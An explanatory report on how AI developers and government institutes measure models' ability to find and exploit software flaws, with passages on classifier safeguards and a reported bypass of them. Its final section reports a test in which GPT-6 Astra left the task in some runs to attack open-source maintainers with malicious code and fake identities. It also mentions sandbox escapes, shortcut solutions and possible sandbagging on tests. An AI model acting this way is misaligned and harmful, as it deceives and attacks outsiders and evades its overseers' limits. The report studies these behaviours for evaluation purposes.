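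A fuzzer would be unlikely to stumble on that combination, so this is good evidence that the model can reason about code. It is weaker evidence of offensive ability, because the result is only a crash, which would not count as a functional exploit under OpenAI's Critical definition. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they needed about a thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, and could not have known in advance which would succeed. The same runs produced several dozen other findings.

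The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that fuzzers have tested exhaustively. FFmpeg labels each part of a frame with the number of the slice it belongs to, and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets that number and FFmpeg writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. They also report that Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

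Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview went much further in other cases, writing a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also built an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone who could reach a file server take full control of it without logging in. They say it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user directed it to. If so, the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" described Mythos Preview's results in April better than Astra's in September, when OpenAI could cite one browser and one kernel.

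However, an outside partner that tested an early version reported that the model failed to find any new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. As with Astra, the developer reported successes against hardened products, while an outside tester saw the model fail against a well-defended target.

Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a remote exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This matters for frameworks like Google's and Amazon's, which are based on how much a model helps attackers. However, an engineer at an AI company is not a typical novice, and these are anecdotes without a count of failed attempts.

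### What outsiders could check

At the announcement, over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were unpatched, so Anthropic could responsibly describe fewer than 1% of them. Outsiders could study the OpenBSD flaw and the FFmpeg fixes and confirm that these bugs were real, old and subtle. They had to trust Anthropic on nearly everything else, including the browser exploit that chained four flaws and the claim about every major system. Epoch AI could later compile only the public evidence.

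The hashes that Carlini and colleagues published for some withheld documents prove that Anthropic had written something by April, but not that the contents were right. Their 135-day limit on withholding details expired by 20 August for flaws reported by 7 April. But the 135 days start when Anthropic reports a flaw, and it was holding reports back until people had checked them, so flaws still waiting to be checked had no deadline.

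The largest claim was that the model had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Professional contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to over a thousand critical flaws. However, Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the most severe bugs first, so the 198 reports are not a random sample. The check is good evidence that the model wasn't inventing bugs, but weaker evidence for the total.

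Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, provided better confirmation when it credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws in the browser. But Mozilla was counting flaws rather than exploits, and the earlier Firefox 147 test had shown that the model might turn only a few of a browser's crashes into code execution.

### Project Glasswing and the decision to withhold the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, to give defenders a head start. Members had to agree to use it only for cybersecurity. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports about 150 member organisations by June. Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzers did, but think attackers could gain more at first if developers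 release them carelessly.

Within the programme, Anthropic monitored use but did not block it. It distinguished prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary security work such as looking for vulnerabilities. The partners needed the last two to fix their own products, so Anthropic could not usefully block them, and its main safeguard was the choice of partners.

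Anthropic wrote in the card that its scaling policy did not require any of this. There is a decent case for leaving such a decision to judgement. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It is hard to write a good threshold for a skill that appears as a side effect. A threshold tied to the usual tests would not have helped much either, because the model had saturated nearly all of them. It solved all 35 of the capture-the-flag challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set, in every one of ten attempts. Using its judgement also allowed Anthropic to give the model to defenders without releasing it to the public. A rule that only permitted or forbade release might have prevented that.

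The objection is that a single judgement doesn't commit Anthropic to deciding the same way again. Anthropic could be cautious in April because it believed its model was well ahead. It might decide differently if a rival were already selling an equally capable model, or if it badly needed the revenue. The card does contain a plan for future models with strong hacking skills. For general releases, Anthropic said it would block prohibited uses and, "in many or most cases", high-risk ones. Outsiders can compare later releases with that plan, but the phrase "many or most" gives Anthropic wide discretion over high-risk uses. The April decision looks right on the evidence Anthropic had, but it would have been more reassuring if Anthropic had been applying a rule.

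### Fable 5: the same model with a weaker one behind it

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, released to the public, has the same weights but uses classifiers to screen requests. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It was using "threshold" loosely, not referring to one in its scaling policy.

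Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic in two stages. A probe, a small detector that needs little compute, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the exchange. The system uses both results to decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5%.

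Anthropic concluded that an attacker gets no more from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8, which was already public, so it reported no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. That conclusion depends on the classifiers working. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model could often do some work before the classifiers intervened. The benchmark's requests are also undisguised, while a real attacker would try to hide their purpose.

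Amazon researchers soon found a way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

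Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed no special capability. It said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Comparing what a bypass exposes with what other models can do is a reasonable way to judge it, and uplift thresholds use the same logic. But Anthropic made this comparison itself, after the event.

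Anthropic says the bypass reached only what it calls the safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a slight bypass still yields nothing dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more innocent coding and debugging requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the classifiers were overcautious, but pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the public's real alternative to Fable was Opus, not an unrestricted Mythos.

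The government's order was also discretionary, and those subject to it objected to that. Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" and for regulation that applies to all developers equally. CyberScoop quoted Christopher Padilla, a former US export-control official, as saying the administration's record on AI showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A milder form of this criticism applies to a company that decides case by case which of its models are too dangerous to release.

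### Higher scores, same tier

Under Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a model is in Tier 1 if it gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself, developing "novel offensive capability" and adapting to keep its foothold in a network. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1 in June. It wrote that the tiers inform which safeguards it must build before a broad release, but that it had chosen to add extra safeguards for Fable 5 because the model did well in tests.

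In its 1 September system card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the model in Tier 1 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2. The table compares scores measured with the safeguards off. Claude Opus 5 is a cheaper model that Anthropic released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Firefox 147: full exploits | OSS-Fuzz: any crash | OSS-Fuzz: targets with top score |
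|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 61.5% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 78.7% | 17 |

Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models have hardly improved at causing crashes on OSS-Fuzz, but they have become much better at exploitation. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 222 of 410 runs. Opus 5 crashed about as many targets as Mythos 5 but took control of far fewer. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that this is partly because Anthropic avoided training the model on relevant material. Developers may therefore have some control over how well a model exploits flaws, even though the skill first appeared in Mythos Preview without deliberate training.

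A model with this record fits neither tier well. Tier 1 refers to known techniques and Tier 2 to complete, autonomous operations, and neither mentions zero-days. A model could find unknown flaws in every browser and stay in Tier 1 as long as it couldn't run a whole attack alone. In September, five months after reporting thousands of new vulnerabilities, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". It evidently doesn't count a new zero-day as novel, whereas OpenAI lists new zero-days among its examples of novelty. Even a new technique may not be enough, since Mythos Preview had exploited a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine by a method that nobody had published for it. Anthropic has not explained what would count as novel.

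Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened one of the safeguards. From version 5.1, anyone may use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs. Exploit development is still prohibited. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. That is true of commercial products, but attackers can read open-source software as easily as its maintainers can, and most of the finds that Anthropic described in April were in open-source software. The change is also in tension with Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That may be true of building exploits, because the classifiers route those requests to Opus 4.8, but users looking for flaws in source code now get the stronger model.

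Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement: one underlying model, cyber safeguards on the public version, and an application process for organisations that want the other version. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities and less inclined to break out of its test environment. The second change is in the model's behaviour and doesn't reduce what an attacker could do with it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. More accurate classifiers could explain both, but the drop in blocked requests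 isn't enough to show that the classifiers have improved.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic bases its verdicts under its scaling policy on "vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up, and then decides whether the model has crossed a line. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but on biology he wants to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. The same question applies to the cyber tiers, because Anthropic has named no score that would move a model to Tier 2. The score on the Firefox test is already 98%, which leaves almost no room for a higher threshold.

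## What have Google DeepMind and other developers reported?

Google DeepMind has a written cyber threshold and publishes some of the scores it uses to judge whether its models have reached it. Gemini models first triggered the early warning for that threshold in 2025, but Google judged that they were still below the threshold. Meanwhile, Google's security teams were using AI to find unknown flaws in real software, but Google left those discoveries out of its published reasoning on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. There is much less evidence on xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

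### How Google judged Gemini 3 Pro

Google explained its method in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the cyber alert threshold, and Google then confirmed that both were below the Critical Capability Level.

That level concerns how much a model helps attackers, so Google began by estimating what attackers spend. Its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. One or two experts per attack estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI could automate. These estimates are rough and come from very few people, but Google can use them to relate test scores to an attacker's costs.

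The "key skills" benchmark covers reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden, but finding unknown vulnerabilities is not one of its four skills. Its original set has 50 capture-the-flag challenges, 12 of them hard. Each challenge tests one difficult step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 12 hard challenges, the Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted them.

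Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving a challenge given 200 attempts, but only about a 10% chance given ten. The score of 11 is therefore the number of challenges Gemini 3 Pro solved at least once, and doesn't measure how reliably it solves them. Counting any success is sensible when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability, since attackers can retry too.

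Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had prepared 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. For example, a model might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines behind it and exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google called these results preliminary, but they were its main reason for the verdict "CCL not reached" (CCL stands for Critical Capability Level).

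The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not run such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about the threshold, which depends on how much the model helps an attacker. A model that completed three of the four stages every time would also score zero, yet it could save a human attacker most of the work. Google wrote that "full or partial automation" of these skills is how AI would make attacks cheaper, so the number of stages completed would have been more informative.

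Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, including basic reverse engineering, but did worse on hard ones. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

### The verdicts of 2026

Google found that the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also met the alert threshold but did not reach the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of companies' documents. Google kept the safeguards in place.

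For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model released in September 2026, Google relied mostly on its predecessor's results. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of the framework's tracked or critical levels. Google found no material improvement in the areas the framework covers and concluded that the new model was "also unlikely to reach any" of those levels.

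Google described the same model differently in its launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. It advertised substantial gains over 3.7 Flash in coding and reasoning, and credited them partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". Both accounts could be true if the training improved the model's coding without making it much more useful to attackers. But the card does not mention that Google had trained the model heavily in cybersecurity since the last full assessment.

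### Big Sleep and the flaws in SQLite

Google's best-known AI system for finding vulnerabilities is Big Sleep, an agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero. Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real find, a memory-corruption flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The flaw was a buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory just before the area it has reserved, rather than just past the end as in the Dolby overflow. The team considered the flaw exploitable and reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

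The flaw was a zero-day, but the faulty code had not yet been officially released, so ordinary users were never at risk. The find is good evidence that in 2024 an AI agent could discover a subtle flaw in well-tested software, though it did not show that the agent could build a working attack.

In July 2025, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a second SQLite vulnerability, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers were preparing to use. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* quotes Google as saying that the flaw was "only known to threat actors". This discovery was more urgent than the one in 2024, but the AI's contribution is harder to judge. Google Cloud explains that Google combined Big Sleep with information from its threat intelligence group, so people had probably narrowed the search before the agent began.

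Google later published a list of 20 flaws Big Sleep had found in open-source software. According to Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI*, the agent finds and reproduces each flaw on its own, and human experts check the finding before Google reports it. The list would be better evidence if it included the number of candidates the experts rejected. Particle.news also gives CVE-2025-6965 a severity score of 7.2, which is High on the usual scale, although Google called the flaw critical.

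### Gemini models for defenders

In July 2026, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind (2026) limited access to governments and trusted partners because attackers could use the same skills. ThaiCERT's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) reports that the model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities in a test on the V8 JavaScript engine, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6.

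The ordinary model found 85% as many flaws as the specialised model, which is restricted. Restricting the specialised model therefore withholds only a modest part of the ability to find flaws, so the safeguards on the ordinary model matter more. However, the specialised model found ten flaws that the others missed.

Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, came out on 2 September, the day after OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Google offers it through the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a service for trusted customers, government agencies and security partners. Participants use the model with CodeMender, software that organises finding, verifying and fixing flaws. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports over 650 partners, more than four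 times the membership reported for Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June.

SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the model scored 86.2% on CyberGym. SiliconANGLE lists 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead over Mythos 5 is only about 36 of the 1,507 flaws in CyberGym. These flaws are N-days, meaning they were already known, although Google presented the score as a result in "autonomous vulnerability discovery".

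Google reported one example from real software, in which its cloud security researchers used the model to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours. Such a discovery usually takes months. Google did not name the software, describe the flaw or say how much the researchers had prepared beforehand. It said it had prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them, so the example is evidence only that the model can help find flaws.

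### Do these finds affect the formal verdict?

Big Sleep's finds apparently did not count toward Google's cyber verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Google published that model's report a year after Big Sleep's first SQLite find, but the cyber section does not mention Big Sleep. Google based the verdict on the challenge sets and outside testing. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash covers the public model and does not mention the Cyber version that Google launched with it.

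Google has a reasonable case for keeping them separate, because its threshold covers the whole attack. If finding and exploiting a flaw made up a fifth of an attack's cost, free zero-days would cut that cost by only a fifth. In addition, Google's own experts use Big Sleep, which criminals can't simply buy.

Even so, the finds are relevant to Google's own method, which estimates the resources needed for each phase of an attack. A drop from months of expert work to two hours should change the estimate for any attack that needs a previously unknown flaw. Attackers can also build their own tools around a public model, much as OpenAI did to get Linux exploits from GPT-5.6 Sol. In each assessment, Google could report what the model finds with the help of Google's experts and tools, and estimate how much of that an outsider could reproduce. Such finds are the most realistic evidence Google has,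 although they would not settle the verdict on their own.

### Gemini 4

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October 2026. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that trusted defenders got access first, without cyber guardrails. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

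This staged release is not a sign that Argon reached the Critical Capability Level, because Google had restricted 3.8 Flash Cyber in much the same way while judging the ordinary 3.8 Flash unlikely to reach any such level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a seven-page cyber chapter that covers threat models, an assessment against the Critical Capability Level and independent testing, with conclusions on page 39. Separate sections cover how well the safeguards detect cyber misuse and resist attempts to bypass them. The chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks has a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly. The cyber chapter has no section with that title, although deliberately doing badly would also undermine any cyber test that treats failure as evidence that the model lacks a capability.

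A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed at the end of October, again for vetted defenders first. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and that Google now claims to lead in exploiting vulnerabilities as well as in finding and fixing them. GPT-5.5 scored 58% when Lee and colleagues tested it, though perhaps on a different version of the benchmark. The benchmark consists of known flaws, so Carbon's score does not show how many zero-days it can find. The emphasis on exploitation is a marked change from September, when Google stressed that it had put patching first.

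### xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and open-weight developers

xAI compares its models with human experts. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company reported that outside testing had put the model's ability to carry out whole cyberattacks below that of a human professional. This is useful to know, but it leaves open whether Grok 4 could find zero-days, since a model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, as Claude Opus 4.6 was. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assesses cybersecurity as a dual-use capability, separately from its tests of whether the model behaves safely.

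Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member's framework treats cyber as a key risk. The Forum adds that companies must weigh how much a model helps defenders, since most of the relevant skills help both attackers and defenders. A company can therefore decide to release a model despite a dangerous ability it takes seriously. Treating cyber as a key risk does not oblige a company to search for zero-days before release or to publish what it finds.

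Meta has also published a benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, that other developers use. Before Big Sleep, Google's researchers built an agent called Naptime and used it to improve on the benchmark's best scores. That improvement mostly reflects better tools around a model, so it doesn't show how capable Meta's own models are.

Open-weight developers have the most reason to test before release, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train away its refusals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and found that some had published nothing on dangerous capabilities. The comparison dates from July 2025, so it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI do now. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developer Moonshot, said that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could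 find the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to find. If so, anyone who can run a large model already has that ability, whatever tests Moonshot ran.

In the table, "not established" does not mean that a developer ran no tests or found nothing.

| Developer and model | Test used | Real unknown flaws reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Key skills: 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 whole attacks | None in the cyber assessment | Alert reached, Critical Capability Level not reached |
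| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Comparison with Gemini 3.7 Flash | A critical flaw, found by the Cyber version | "Unlikely" to reach any level; the card does not cover the Cyber version |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Assessment against the Critical Capability Level, with outside testing | A critical flaw in hospital software | Not established |
| Google, Big Sleep (from 2024) | Searches of real software | Two SQLite flaws and a list of 20 open-source flaws | None; it is an agent, and Google's verdicts cover models |
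| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Outside testing of whole attacks | Not established | Below a human professional |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Cyber is a key risk in their frameworks | Not established | Not established |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Not established | Not established | Not established |

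## What do government testing bodies measure, and do they set thresholds?

Government testers can run the same tests on models from many developers, including some that publish no cyber results of their own. The two most active are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both publish grades, trends and comparisons between models, but apparently neither has set a level of hacking ability at which a developer must act. Their published tests also involve an easier task than the one OpenAI's Critical threshold describes, because the flaws in them are either planted or already public.

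### AISI's graded tasks

AISI is a research body within the British government that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and now also uses simulated networks. Its suite of short tasks covers areas such as vulnerability research, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, defines four grades by the experience a person would typically need:

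- technical non-expert: a technical background but little knowledge of security, like a data analyst
- apprentice: one to three years in security
- practitioner: three to ten years
- expert: more than ten years

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. Results at this level may be based on few tasks, though, since only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are expert tasks.

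AISI also converts its results into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that the best models' horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. These figures are approximate because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

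AISI is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, which AISI knows is low. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

A low, fixed limit is sensible for tracking a trend because it keeps old and new models comparable. It is a poor choice for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold such as OpenAI's, which concerns the most a model can do. A government score produced to track a trend could therefore mislead anyone who used it to make that decision.

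### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, but short tasks test the skills involved only separately. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute started using cyber ranges partly to overcome the limits of capture-the-flag tests.

The range AISI cites most, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network, scouts it, and tries to gain full control. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

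In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more about as often. Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, are better evidence of improvement. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned that the earlier failure did not show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

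Other models soon completed The Last Ones too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished it in one of 10 attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish in July, could therefore sometimes do what only a restricted model could do in April.

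### CAISI's rankings

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, relies on public benchmarks more than AISI does. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses two current cyber tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reported no cyber results itself.

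| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 perform about equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges, but Mythos Preview is much better at building exploits. CAISI nevertheless combines these results with those of older tests into one score per model. It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, on a scale where a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The scale compares models with each other but doesn't define a level at which a model becomes dangerous.

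CAISI used this scale to judge that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI reached the same conclusion from its own short tasks, but on its ranges GLM-5.2 did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5. AISI concluded that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This is perhaps the most useful result government testers have published, because defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

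In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. Scores also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same assessment, but CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier, so the model would have been above a 23% threshold in one test and below it in the other.

### How far this is from a zero-day threshold

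After its April tests, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the ranges have no active defenders and little of the defensive software that real companies use, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers of The Last Ones also built in a path from the first step to the last, as AISI and CAISI point out, and a real network may not have one.

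In these tests, Mythos Preview discovered weaknesses that AISI's experts had put there, so AISI's statement that the model could "discover and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously" is less close to OpenAI's Critical definition than it sounds. The table compares the tests with the part of that definition about exploits.

| Test or threshold | Origin of the flaw | Must the model find it? | Target |
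|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | Planted | Yes | Self-contained exercises |
| AISI's ranges | Planted | Yes | A small network that nobody defends |
| ExploitBench, as CAISI runs it | Real, already public | No | Chrome's JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser |
| OpenAI's Critical, exploit route | Real, unknown to the maintainers | Yes | Many hardened, real-world systems |

The ranges are more relevant to thresholds that concern whole attacks, such as the second route to OpenAI's Critical rating or Tier 2 of Anthropic's compliance framework. A model that finishes The Last Ones has shown it can keep a long operation going without help. But the network has no defenders, so it hardly matches the "reasonably hardened targets" in even OpenAI's lower threshold, High.

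AISI commissioned a different kind of test for thresholds based on help to attackers, like Google's and Amazon's. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people worked on cybersecurity challenges, to measure how much access to AI helps attackers below expert level. This is close to the experiment Amazon's wording suggests, but it ran from September 2025 to January 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so any estimate of uplift from it would already be out of date. Trials with people take months, and models now improve a great deal in that time.

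AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to tell the best models apart. By August, the best US models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that models now take only months to master tests meant to last for years.

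In response, AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring, software that looks for intruders on each machine, and defenders who react during the attack. This would make its tests much closer to attacks on "hardened" targets. AISI also plans to track how well AI finds vulnerabilities in real systems, which would bring its tests closer to measuring "zero-day" discovery.

AISI has made a modest start on using models to find problems in real systems. In a two-week exercise it described in July, staff used several models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for misconfigurations, and found and fixed several real problems. A misconfiguration is a mistake in how an organisation has set up its software, such as giving an account too many permissions. Finding one helps the organisation but doesn't show that a model can find a zero-day in the software itself.

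AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that a July 2026 cyber test reached real people and organisations outside the institute. Anyone testing models on live software therefore needs strict limits on internet access and monitoring that can stop a run at once. Testers can avoid much of this danger by giving the model a private copy of a real product in an isolated laboratory, as Irregular did when it tested GPT-6 Astra without public internet access.

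### Astra's conduct, and cheating in tests

In OpenAI's system card for Astra, AISI's findings cover how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. The outside results in the card's section on hacking ability come from Irregular.

AISI put Astra in a simulation of a difficult cybersecurity test. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the test had failed. Other language models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the test and attacked the makers of open-source software, for example by contributing malicious code or inventing identities to deceive developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra behaved this way more often than previous OpenAI models.

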